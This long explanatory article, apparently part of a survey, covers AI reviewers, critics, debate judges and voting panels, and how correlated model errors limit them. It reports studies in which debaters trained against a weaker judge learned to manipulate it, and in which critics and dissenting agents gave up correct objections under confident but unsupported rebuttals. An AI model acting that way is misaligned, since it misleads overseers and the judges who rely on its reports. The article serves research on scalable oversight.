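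Tanveer calls the study a controlled pilot, and it has some limitations. Reviewers saw only the last 2,000 characters of long solutions. About 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews were unreadable and counted as acceptances, so its recall may be understated. The study had only one capable outside reviewer, so it can't separate the benefit of a different model family from the benefit of a reviewer that is better at maths. Tanveer describes gpt-oss-20b as cheaper, but the system used about 3,500 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per problem when gpt-oss-20b was the reviewer, compared with 2,200 for self-review.

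Hou, Chang and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Knowing When to Critique*, that models over-correct sound answers when they criticise every answer with the same intensity. They blame methods that assess and correct an answer in one step, because the size of the correction then depends on whether the model writes a critique at all, not on how doubtful the answer is.

Their alternative uses four separate calls to a model. The first answers the question, the second assesses the answer without being allowed to rewrite it, the third criticises the reasoning in light of that assessment, and the fourth writes the final response. On TruthfulQA, the benchmark of common misconceptions, this raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 94.3% to 98.8%. A rival method that combines the views of several simulated experts lowered the score from the same baseline to 85.2%. These scores depend on GPT-4o's marking,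 but the drop is too large to dismiss, and it occurred in a model that had few wrong answers to fix.

### A critic for the reviewer

Since authors act on some false alarms, it may help to check the objections before the author sees them. DeepSeek's researchers used a meta-verifier for this in training. Qiu and Gill (2026), in *Adversarial Review*, do something similar while the system is in use, with a second critic that audits the first. Their protocol for code has five steps:

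1. A main agent writes the code.
2. A reviewer reads the code and lists its faults.
3. A critic checks whether those faults are real and whether the reviewer missed any.
4. The reviewer responds, and the two continue until they agree or have completed five rounds. Nobody may edit the code during this exchange.
5. If they agreed at once that the code has no faults, the system accepts it. Otherwise the main agent edits the code and a new review begins.

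Qiu and Gill used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role and compared six methods on 105 programming problems from LiveCodeBench:

| Method | Agents | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 1 | 77% |
| Author criticises its own code | 1 | 77% |
| One reviewer | 2 | 77% |
| Two independent reviewers | 3 | 75% |
| MARS (three independent reviewers and a meta-reviewer) | 5 | 82% |
| Adversarial Review | 3 | 87% |

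One or two ordinary reviewers made no difference, so the exchange between reviewer and critic seems to have helped. The method's lead over MARS, an earlier method, is only about five problems, too few to show which is better.

The protocol did worse on SWE-PRBench, where systems review 100 real pull requests (proposed changes to a software project). GPT-5.2 compared each system's comments with those of the project's human reviewer. Adversarial Review had an F1 score of 0.457, the lowest of the four methods tested, while a single reviewer scored 0.495. Qiu and Gill examined two cases to find out why.

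In one case, the reviewer listed a real bug and two or three tentative concerns. The critic, whose job was to remove false alarms, accepted all of them and added a speculative bug. GPT-5.2 marked three of the five resulting comments as fabricated.

In the other case, the reviewer approved the code and the critic objected to a real bug, which Qiu and Gill confirmed by hand. The reviewer's rebuttal sounded confident but cited no code. The critic gave in, and the final review left out the bug. MARS caught the bug, perhaps because its reviewers never communicate and so can't persuade each other to drop an objection.

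Qiu and Gill call this false consensus. The reviewer and the critic had to agree before they could finish, and giving in is an easy way to agree. The result would look like two independent checks to someone reading the final review. The explanation is convincing, but with one example of each failure, we can't tell how often either occurs.

To fix this, they changed only the instructions. The critic must now agree, cite code that contradicts the review, or raise a concern without such a citation. If it raises a concern, the reviewer must cite code that confirms or refutes the bug, so a confident reply is no longer enough. The F1 score rose to 0.533, the highest of the methods tested. Qiu and Gill wrote the new instructions after studying failures on the same benchmark, so the gain might be smaller on new pull requests. The benchmark can also count a valid comment as a false alarm if the human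 reviewer didn't make it.

They also tried the protocol on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems in open-source Python projects. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, solved 75.2% of them with Adversarial Review, 72.6% with MARS and 71.6% with no review. Adversarial Review used about 4.5 times as many tokens as no review.

One of these problems shows how the critic can help. In the charting library Matplotlib, clearing a chart also erased the settings that kept some of its labels hidden. In two separate attempts, one with MARS and one with no review, the agent restored the settings after the program had erased them, and both repairs failed the tests. In Adversarial Review, the reviewer made the same mistake at first, but the critic caught it. The agent then removed the step that erased the settings, and its repair passed.

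The same process led an agent to fail a simple task in the astronomy library Astropy, which was to add one new option. The agent working without review added it in 24 lines that passed the tests. In Adversarial Review, the reviewer asked what would happen if a user called a related function separately, and the critic didn't dismiss the question as irrelevant. The agent added code to handle that case, removed a setting that other code relied on, and failed the tests. A reviewer's reasonable question can therefore do damage, as a false statement can.

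### A judge rules

Under the second rule, someone other than the author decides the final answer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the best-known version in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides which is right. The method assumes that judges can recognise a good objection they could not have found themselves. In an early experiment, debaters revealed information that helped a limited judge classify images.

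In 2024, Khan and colleagues tested debate with debaters who could read a text that the judge could not. Debate helped weaker judges find the right answer, and making the debaters more persuasive helped further. But the advantage shrinks when the judge can also read the text, so some of the gain came from debaters finding evidence for the judge rather than from the judge weighing arguments better.

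The latest experiments with human judges, from October 2026, hid no text from the judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. One pair concerned American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of the statements in three turns of up to 100 words. Non-experts chose between the statements before and after reading the debate.

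The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken general belief, such as that supersonic airliners never existed, so they could see whether debate corrected mistakes or only helped people who already knew the subject. They compared debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for one of the statements and the judge can question it.

| Human judges | Right before | Right after |
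|---|---|---|
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy, one judge | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, several judges with a weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Both gains from debate were statistically significant. They are encouraging because the judges had no special access to the truth and an able opponent was trying to mislead the judges. But guessing between two statements would be right 50% of the time, so debate moved single judges from somewhat below chance to somewhat above it. About 42% of single judges still chose the false statement after reading the case against it. When the researchers asked about a related claim instead of the one debated, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but this rise was not statistically significant.

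Results with AI judges were mixed. Without any planted belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after it read the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this drop was just short of statistically significant. Carro and colleagues also let panels of AI judges deliberate. In panels of similar judges, those in the minority gave up right answers more often than they switched from wrong answers to right ones, while the reverse was true in diverse panels.

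Developers would like to train models on a judge's rulings, but this rewards debaters for exploiting the judge's weaknesses. In 2026 work cited by Carro and colleagues, Wells and colleagues trained debaters with a weaker model as the judge. Accuracy on maths problems rose, but the debaters also learned to manipulate the judge.

Each debater in these debates was assigned a side, but a critic reviewing a real conclusion should be free to agree with it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this arrangement in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A strong model solved a problem and argued for its solution, and a critic built on the same model agreed or disagreed. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the judge heard the solver's argument but no critic.

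They used 976 programming problems and the 120 visual puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. They measured performance by macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for recognising right solutions and one for recognising wrong ones, so a judge who accepts every solution scores badly.

| Author and critic | Judge | Task | Change in judge's macro-F1 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
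| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

The first three gains are significant, although the Qwen3.5-122B gain was only 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In these three pairings, the critic made the judges 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to accept a wrong solution, while the judges rejected correct solutions about as often as before. The critics gave the judges something specific to check, such as an input on which the program would fail.

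In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges also checked less themselves once a critic had spoken. They summarised the critic's disagreement as testimony instead of testing whether it was true, so even a correct objection could fail to help. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only if the critic knows more than the judge and the judge verifies what the critic says. That is plausible, but both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show which matters more.

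Letting the author and critic answer each other made no measurable difference. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening position, so an answer, one critique and a ruling may be enough for problems like these. Rebuttals might still matter where a judge can't test an objection directly. They can also do harm, as when the reviewer in Qiu and Gill's experiment talked the critic out of a real bug.

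### Why discussion adds little to a vote

The third rule has no judge. In multi-agent debate, several model instances answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again, and a vote usually decides the final answer. Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that this did worse than a majority vote over the same number of independent answers. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) gave a mathematical reason for this.

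Suppose that five copies of a model are choosing between two answers. Each copy's belief is like a tally, with six points for the right answer and four for the wrong one, so each has a 60% chance of answering correctly. Every copy then reads all five answers, including its own, and adds one point to its tally for the answer each copy gave. On average, three of the five answers are right, so the average tally after the discussion is nine points to six, and the average chance of a correct answer is still 60%.

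A particular discussion can still change the belief. If all five answers happen to be right, the tally becomes 11 to 4, or 73%. If only one is right, it becomes 7 to 8, or 47%. These gains and losses cancel out on average. Mathematicians call a quantity a martingale if its expected next value is always equal to its present one. In general, if a tally has *S* points, a share *p* of them for the right answer, and a copy reads *N* answers that each have a chance *p* of being right, then

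expected new belief = (*S* × *p* + *N* × *p*) / (*S* + *N*) = *p*.

A vote improves on the individual answers because independent mistakes tend to be outnumbered. With five copies that are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time, and with 25 copies, 85%. Discussion can reduce this advantage, because copies that have read the same answers become more likely to make the same mistake. In the five-copy example, one round of discussion before the vote would lower its accuracy from 68.3% to 67.5%.

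The theorem holds when an agent's belief in the right answer equals the average belief of the agents it reads, as it does for identical copies that all read one another. Otherwise, an agent should improve when it reads stronger agents and get worse when it reads weaker ones. Choi and colleagues show that even when the agents differ, a measure of the whole group's belief stays level on average.

They tested the theory with groups of five small models on seven benchmarks. For discussion, the table gives the best average among the nine versions they tried:

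| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best version of discussion, then a vote | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Vote without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |

For Qwen2.5-7B, voting's lead over discussion comes entirely from simple arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and discussion 76%. On the other six benchmarks, their average scores are almost equal. Discussion therefore isn't always harmful, but it takes more computation than a vote and didn't improve these models' results.

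When the researchers used the answer key to stop agents from changing correct answers, average accuracy after five rounds rose from about 71% to 83%. Nobody has an answer key in practice, so they also tried letting agents keep any answer that matched the majority. With two rounds, that raised accuracy from 73.3% to 76.3%, still slightly below a plain vote.

### When reading the arguments helps

In Choi and colleagues' model, agents count answers but don't judge the arguments for them. A real AI model may detect that another agent's argument divides by zero and give that answer less weight. *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds such judgments to the theory by letting each agent award extra points based on its own critical reading.

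Discussion is useful only if agents are better at judging arguments than they were at answering the question. Suppose that each copy in the earlier example awards five extra points after reading the arguments. If it divides them in the same 60:40 ratio as its existing belief, that belief doesn't change. If it gives four points to the right answer and one to the wrong one, the average tally becomes 13 to 7, and its belief in the right answer rises from 60% to 65%. If it gives only two to the right answer, its belief falls to 55%.

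The benefit also shrinks each round, because the same advantage counts for less as the tally grows. In the example, one extra point for the right answer raises the belief by 5 percentage points in the first round, 3.3 in the second and 2.5 in the third. Meanwhile the agents' answers become more alike, which weakens the vote. Liu and colleagues use these two effects to explain why accuracy often rises in the first rounds of a discussion and then declines.

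They then trained models to read critically. During training, a model answers a maths problem several times. The researchers show it two of its own answers, usually ones that disagree, and reward it if it then gives the right final answer. They compared this with ordinary training on the same problems. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of competition maths problems, using the better of two ways to choose the pairs:

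| Model | Ordinary training: vote | Ordinary training: after discussion | Critical reading: vote | Critical reading: after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.8% | 33.6% | 34.1% | 35.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.8% | 52.9% | 54.2% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.2% | 53.6% | 56.7% | 61.6% |

After ordinary training, discussion added almost nothing, as the martingale result predicts. After training in critical reading, it added up to 4.9 points. However, the five agents each answered twice, producing ten answers, while the vote used only five. When Liu and colleagues took a plain vote over 32 answers from the trained 8-billion-parameter model on three of the sets and four answers on the other, accuracy was 65.0%. So the training improved the discussion, but a larger vote may be a better use of the computing power.

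*Breaking the Martingale Curse* (2026) proposes another way around the theorem. It attributes wrong consensus to errors that the agents share, which extra rounds of discussion can't remove.

### Why models abandon right answers

A model's critical reading can also lead it away from the truth. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, formed ten groups of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Some groups had three copies of one model, and others were mixed. They compared a vote on the first answers with a vote after two rounds of discussion:

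| Questions | Groups that improved | Groups that got worse | Range of changes (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 0 | 10 | −8.0 to −0.8 |
| General knowledge | 3 | 7 | −12.0 to +5.6 |
| School maths | 6 | 4 | −6.8 to +4.4 |

Some of these changes are small enough to be due to chance, but the pattern on common-sense questions is consistent. More answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. A weak member could also lower the group's accuracy even when stronger models outnumbered it. On general knowledge, for example, the accuracy of a group with two copies of Llama and one of Mistral fell from 51.8% to 43.6%.

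An agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent in the group agreed with it. Some agents that kept their answers in the first round abandoned them after the second. This suggests that the models treated disagreement itself as evidence, as they did when a user objected without giving a reason. This can be reasonable, since a model that disagrees with two equally able models usually has good reason to doubt its answer. But when it abandons a right answer without finding a fault in its reasoning, the group loses the only right answer it had.

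Wynn and colleagues told the agents that they would receive a payoff only for correct answers. This did not significantly reduce the number of right answers they abandoned, and in many cases the number rose. A general instruction to care about the truth seems less effective than Qiu and Gill's requirement to cite specific evidence, though nobody has compared the two directly. The models in this experiment were small and are now old. Larger and newer models may be better at keeping their right answers, but Carro and colleagues' panels of AI judges show a similar weakness.

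### When agreement stops being a warning

Discussion among AI agents can destroy useful information even when it leaves accuracy unchanged. If three agents answer a medical question independently and disagree, a clinician should probably look at the case. *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues, November 2026) examined whether agreement still helps identify which cases need a clinician after the agents have consulted one another.

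In their system, a model played three specialists who each analysed a question and voted. A coordinator summarised the three analyses in a short report. The specialists read the report and voted again, and a last call to the model chose the final answer. The researchers tried three open models on 1,272 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam and on 2,000 Vietnamese exam questions. These are the results for the American questions, before and after consultation:

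| | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 81.2% → 96.8% | 90.3% → 96.1% | 55.8% → 83.7% |
| Unanimous answers that are right | 89.9% → 84.5% | 94.0% → 92.0% | 79.9% → 70.9% |
| All three agree on a wrong answer | 8.2% → 15.0% | 5.4% → 7.7% | 11.2% → 24.3% |
| Accuracy of the majority's first answer and of the final answer | 84.1% → 83.3% | 90.7% → 90.7% | 66.5% → 67.1% |

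Accuracy hardly changed, but the specialists agreed more often, and their agreement became a weaker sign that an answer was right. The researchers measured the chance that a right final answer had more agreement behind it than a wrong one, counting ties as half, so 50% is no better than guessing. This chance fell from 69% to 54% for Qwen3-32B, and it also fell for the other two models and on the Vietnamese questions.

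When Qwen3-32B's three specialists voted unanimously after consultation, their answer was right 90% of the time if they had agreed from the start, but only 59% of the time if they had first split two to one. Someone who saw only the final vote could not tell which had happened.

This happened because dissenters gave in almost regardless of whether they were right. When Qwen3-32B's votes split two to one, a lone specialist with the right answer switched to the majority's answer 72% of the time, and one with a wrong answer switched 76% of the time. Across all the models and questions, lone specialists who were right gave in 59% to 72% of the time.

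Nguyen and colleagues used a simulation to test whether growing agreement was itself the problem. When they let only mistaken dissenters switch, the measure for Qwen3-32B stayed at 66%, with about the same final level of agreement. When right and wrong dissenters switched at the same rate, it fell to 55%, close to the observed value. Consultation would therefore have done little harm to the warning signal if the specialists had been better at recognising when they were right.

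Two changes to the system did not solve the problem. When the specialists read one another's full analyses instead of a summary, consulting still made their agreement much less informative. The same happened with three different models, although their agreement was more reliable than usual before they consulted. The experiment used exam questions instead of patients, and open models of moderate size, so it can't show how large the effect would be with the best current systems or with real cases.

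The remedy uses votes the system has already collected. Suppose that a hospital lets Qwen3-32B answer 80% of the American questions and sends the rest to a clinician. If the hospital chooses which questions to send by agreement after consultation, 15.5% of the model's answers are wrong, hardly better than the 16.7% error rate with no clinician. If it uses the votes from before consultation, 10.2% are wrong. Skipping consultation whenever the first three votes agreed changed accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points and cut the average number of calls to the model from nine to between 4.5 and 7.

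## Shared errors among critics

A second critic is useful only if it catches something the first one missed. Voting also helps most when critics make independent mistakes, but AI models often err on the same items, even when different companies built them.

### The effective number of votes

Researchers measure this overlap with a correlation. They give each judge a 1 for every item it gets wrong and a 0 for every item it gets right. The correlation between two judges' scores is 0 if knowing where one is wrong doesn't help predict where the other is wrong, and 1 if both are wrong on exactly the same items.

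Averaging over a panel works by cancelling out mistakes, and shared mistakes don't cancel. If *k* judges' errors all have the same variance σ², and every pair has the same correlation ρ, then

variance of the panel's average error = σ² × (1 + (*k* − 1) × ρ) / *k*.

For *n* independent judges, the variance would be σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

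effective number of votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × ρ).

Nine judges with a mean correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same mean correlation, ρ, raises this number towards 1/ρ, or about 2.6, but never above it.

| Judges | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.391 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
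| 9 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| Ceiling | 10 | 5 | 2.6 |

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.2 are worth more than a hundred with a correlation of 0.391. The formula doesn't give the panel's accuracy, which also depends on how good the judges are.

### Nine judges from seven families

The figure of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). The panel's nine models came from seven developers and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They answered benchmark questions rather than reviewing an AI's conclusions. In two of the datasets, MNLI and SNLI, they read a pair of sentences and decided whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two hypotheses. Each of these three datasets supplied 1,000 items with 100 human labels apiece, and the majority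 label counted as the right answer. In a fourth test, RewardBench, the models chose the better of two responses to a prompt.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Panel's majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Predicted for independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

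The panel beat its best member only on MNLI, by two items in a thousand. That comparison slightly understates the panel's value, because nobody can identify the best judge without an answer key. The average judge was right on 67.5% of the MNLI items, so using the panel would still be better than choosing a judge at random.

Unanimous agreement was also weaker evidence of correctness than it would be if the judges erred independently. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of the MNLI items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. With independent errors, the figure would have been about 0.02%.

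Weighting the votes more cleverly didn't help much, and no set of weights can recover the right answer when every judge makes the same mistake. One method gave more weight to the more accurate judges, which requires some known answers, and raised MNLI accuracy from 72.0% to 72.2%. Another estimated each judge's habits from the pattern of agreement alone. It lowered MNLI accuracy to 70.7% but raised AlphaNLI accuracy to 89.5%. That was the best result of the two methods, and it closed only about a tenth of the gap to independent judges. A third method, which chose weights to offset the correlations between judges, gained 1.4 points on RewardBench but lost 2.5 on AlphaNLI.

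Rewording the judges' instructions, reordering the labels and sampling more randomly all left the panel at about 2.2 effective votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the number to 1.94, and keeping only the best judge from each developer lowered it to 1.93. The three pairs of judges with the most similar errors each came from two different companies. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60.

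Any group of judges will tend to get hard items wrong. To account for this, Kohli grouped items by how much the human annotators disagreed, but difficulty measured this way explained only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall on MNLI. The remainder doesn't necessarily come from a bias that the models share, because an item can be easy for people and hard for every current model.

Human annotators scored higher, with 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. Kohli simulated the human panel by drawing ten labels at random for each item from the pool of 100, as if the annotators were interchangeable. Kohli also took the majority view of those same annotators as the right answer, so a mistake that most of them shared would have counted as correct. People may well err more independently than models do, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

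### When the judge makes the author's mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It used two public collections of AI answers to multiple-choice questions. In one, with 71 models, the average pair agreed on 60% of the questions both got wrong, compared with 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. In the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

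Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models with the same underlying architecture. Pairs of more accurate models also agreed more often, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. A developer who replaces both author and critic with better models may therefore end up with fewer errors, but with a larger share of them common to both models.

Shared errors also distort the marks a judge gives. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for the others, so a wrong answer counted as right whenever the judge had made the same mistake. Here is an invented example with 1,000 questions. The judge gets 200 wrong, the author gets 300 wrong, and 150 of these are the same questions. Both are right on 650. The author's mark depends on how often they also agree on the 150:

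| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Questions marked right | Author's mark | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% (chance, with four options) | 650 + 50 | 70% | 70% |
| 60% (the average pair) | 650 + 90 | 74% | 70% |
| 97% (two closely related Llama models) | 650 + 145 | 79.5% | 70% |

In the real data, judges likewise overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same provider. They underrated models more accurate than themselves, because they couldn't recognise a right answer to a question they had got wrong. This underrating is a concern when an older model is used to check a newer one. A critic that reads the author's working might still spot an error it would have made itself, so the distortion could be smaller in adversarial review than in this test.

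### Voting and pooling

These results suggest that extra critics add little, but tests that plant errors in human-written papers suggest that they are worth adding. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026), the best system found 71 of 100 planted errors, and all the systems together found 93. In the paper-review benchmark by Nguyen and colleagues, the best single model found 71.6% of the errors, and the models together found 83.3%.

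The two kinds of study combine critics' findings differently. A majority vote lets through an error that only one of nine critics finds, whereas pooling the findings catches it. Suppose that each critic has a 20% chance of catching a subtle error, independently of the others. With three critics, a majority vote has about a 10% chance of catching it, which is worse than a single critic, while pooling has a 49% chance.

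Shared errors reduce the benefit of pooling without removing it. If two critics miss shares *m*₁ and *m*₂ of the errors, and their misses have correlation ρ, then

share that both miss = *m*₁ × *m*₂ + ρ × √(*m*₁ × (1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂ × (1 − *m*₂)).

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula for two models that check the same claims: if each misses a share m of errors and their misses have correlation ρ, both miss m² + ρm(1 − m). Two critics that each catch 60% of errors both miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% if they are independent, so together they catch 84%. At a correlation of 0.4, both miss 16% + 0.4 × 24% = 25.6%, so together they catch 74%.

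The same calculation applies to false alarms. If each critic objects to 10% of sound conclusions, the pair objects to 19% if the false alarms are independent, and to 15% at a correlation of 0.4. The table applies these rates to 1,000 conclusions of which 100 are wrong:

| Reject a conclusion if | Correlation | Errors caught | False alarms | Share of rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
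| One critic, working alone, objects | – | 60 | 90 | 40% |
| Either of two critics objects | 0 | 84 | 171 | 33% |
| Either of two critics objects | 0.4 | 74 | 139 | 35% |
| Both critics object | 0 | 36 | 9 | 80% |
| Both critics object | 0.4 | 46 | 41 | 52% |

Pooling therefore raises recall but lowers precision. At a correlation of 0.4, the second critic finds 14 more real errors and raises 49 more false alarms. Whether pooling is worthwhile depends on how harmful a missed error is and how quickly someone can dismiss a false alarm. An objection is more likely to be right when both critics raise it, but the increase is much smaller if they tend to raise the same false alarms.

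Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, compared the two rules on human-graded olympiad proofs. A majority vote over repeated checks left the results almost unchanged, while rejecting a proof after any one objection improved them steadily as the number of checks grew. Their best method also checked progressively smaller pieces of the proof. With GPT-5-mini, it raised the share of flawed proofs rejected from about 68% to 84%, and the share of sound proofs rejected from 8% to 14%.

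Some of those apparent false alarms pointed to real errors that the graders had overlooked. The researchers read 20 proofs that GPT-5 had rejected contrary to the official grade. They found a critical error in nine and a minor one in nine, and judged GPT-5's objection baseless in the other two. For a much smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 objections were baseless.

*Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) found the same trade-off in reviews of human-written computer-architecture papers. Going from four AI reviewers to ten raised the share of human reviewers' comments they covered from 72% to 85%, but also produced more complaints about things that weren't problems.

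### A second model or a second reading

Running the same critic twice is the easiest way to get a second opinion, but both runs have the same gaps in knowledge. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 pieces of AI-written work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) with 150 planted errors. According to the run logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the pieces. Two fresh reviews by that model together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%.

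The two models' misses were still far from independent. Alone, Claude's review found 56 errors and GPT-5.4's found 64. If their misses had been independent, the two reviews together would have found 64% of the errors. By the formula above, their misses had a correlation of about 0.31.

The experiment supports using a second model, but less strongly than the 14-point gain suggests. Part of the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. Its single review found as many errors as the two Claude reviews combined, and the mixed pair's lead over two GPT-5.4 reviews (82 errors against 76, on 29 of the pieces) could be due to chance. The scoring may also have favoured GPT-5.4, because a program matched the reviewers' comments to Korean descriptions of the errors, and 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in this run were in English.

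Repeated checks can quickly stop finding new errors. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) used 16 AI-written proofs of research-level statements in which mathematicians had identified 24 errors. One direct check by GPT-5.5 found 54% of the errors, and further checks added almost nothing. When the same model first rewrote the proof as self-contained pieces and checked each separately, it found 66% in one pass, and repeating those checks raised this to 71%. The single-pass difference is only about three errors, but it suggests that changing how a model checks a proof can reveal errors that repeating the same check misses.

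Using a critic from another developer doesn't guarantee different errors either. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families on fixed true-or-false claims, training a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal numbers. With one kind of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another kind of classifier that share rose slightly.

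If two critics each miss 40% of errors and their misses have a correlation of 0.4, 25.6% of errors go undetected by both. Lowering the correlation to 0.3 reduces this share to 23.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.4 but lowering each critic's miss rate to 30% reduces it to 17.4%. A less capable critic chosen for being different can therefore leave more errors undetected than a better one that resembles the first. Critics can also be deliberately made to differ in ways other than choosing another brand.

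### Newer models and open-ended work

Kohli's panel used models available in 2025, and its tasks had two or three possible answers. Shared errors persist in newer models. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The mean correlation between their errors was 0.46 on a mix of easier questions and 0.38 on a harder set, which makes the 15 models worth about 2.0 and 2.4 independent votes, respectively. Across all 455 possible groups of three, a simple majority vote was on average 2 points less accurate than the group's best member on the easier questions and 10 points less accurate on the harder ones. Many groups combined one strong model with two weaker ones that could outvote it.

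Chen also points out that no vote can produce a right answer that none of the members gave. The limit on a panel is therefore the share of questions that every member gets wrong, and the correlations between pairs don't determine that share. Imagine two panels of three critics and a set of errors that fall into four equal groups:

| | First panel catches | Second panel catches |
|---|---|---|
| Critic A | Groups 1 and 2 | Groups 3 and 4 |
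| Critic B | Groups 1 and 3 | Groups 2 and 4 |
| Critic C | Groups 1 and 4 | Groups 2 and 3 |
| All three together | Every error | 75% of errors |

Every critic on both panels catches half of the errors, and the correlation between any two critics on the same panel is zero. Yet the first panel misses none of the errors, and the second misses a quarter of them. Someone who wants to know what a large panel will miss has to test the whole panel on known errors.

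In Chen's largest test, all 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 competition maths problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model that used only the correlations between pairs of AI models predicted about 2%. The true excess could be smaller, because 17 is a small number and a mistake in the answer key would also make every model look wrong.

Multiple-choice tests probably understate how often a whole panel of models fails together on proofs, diagnoses and research findings, which have no list of options. With four options and dozens of models, at least one model will often be right by luck. On 79 graduate-level science questions, at least one model chose the right option every time. When Chen removed the options and asked for a written answer, there were ten questions that every model got wrong.

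Critics of open-ended work have more ways to differ, since each can object to a different passage. But AI reviewers of human-written papers in *Nature*-family journals made the same criticism about six times as often as pairs of human reviewers did, according to *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026).

Forecasts seem to show an even stronger overlap, though the reported correlation exaggerates the problem. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found a mean correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster, so three forecasters who answered 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception. The correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for human forecasters comes from other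 research, so it may not be comparable.

Gorbett and colleagues extend consistency checks to pairs of models, which makes it possible to detect some shared errors without an answer key. They give both models two claims of which exactly one is true, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If both models accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim. On three of the datasets, when a typical pair of models agreed on a pair of claims, they shared a mistake between 8% and 37% of the time, and the check could prove a rate of at least 2% to 11%. The models had to answer yes or no without reasoning first, so the rates may be lower in ordinary use. The check misses the most troublesome case, in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are then consistent.

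## Methods that make critics differ

Adding critics that make the same mistakes helps little, so developers have tried to make the members of a panel differ. They can train models to differ, pass on only the answers that disagree, combine models from different companies, or tell one member to object. Most tests of these methods measure how many questions a team of models answers correctly, and few measure how many errors critics find, so most of the evidence about critics is indirect.

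### How spread helps an average

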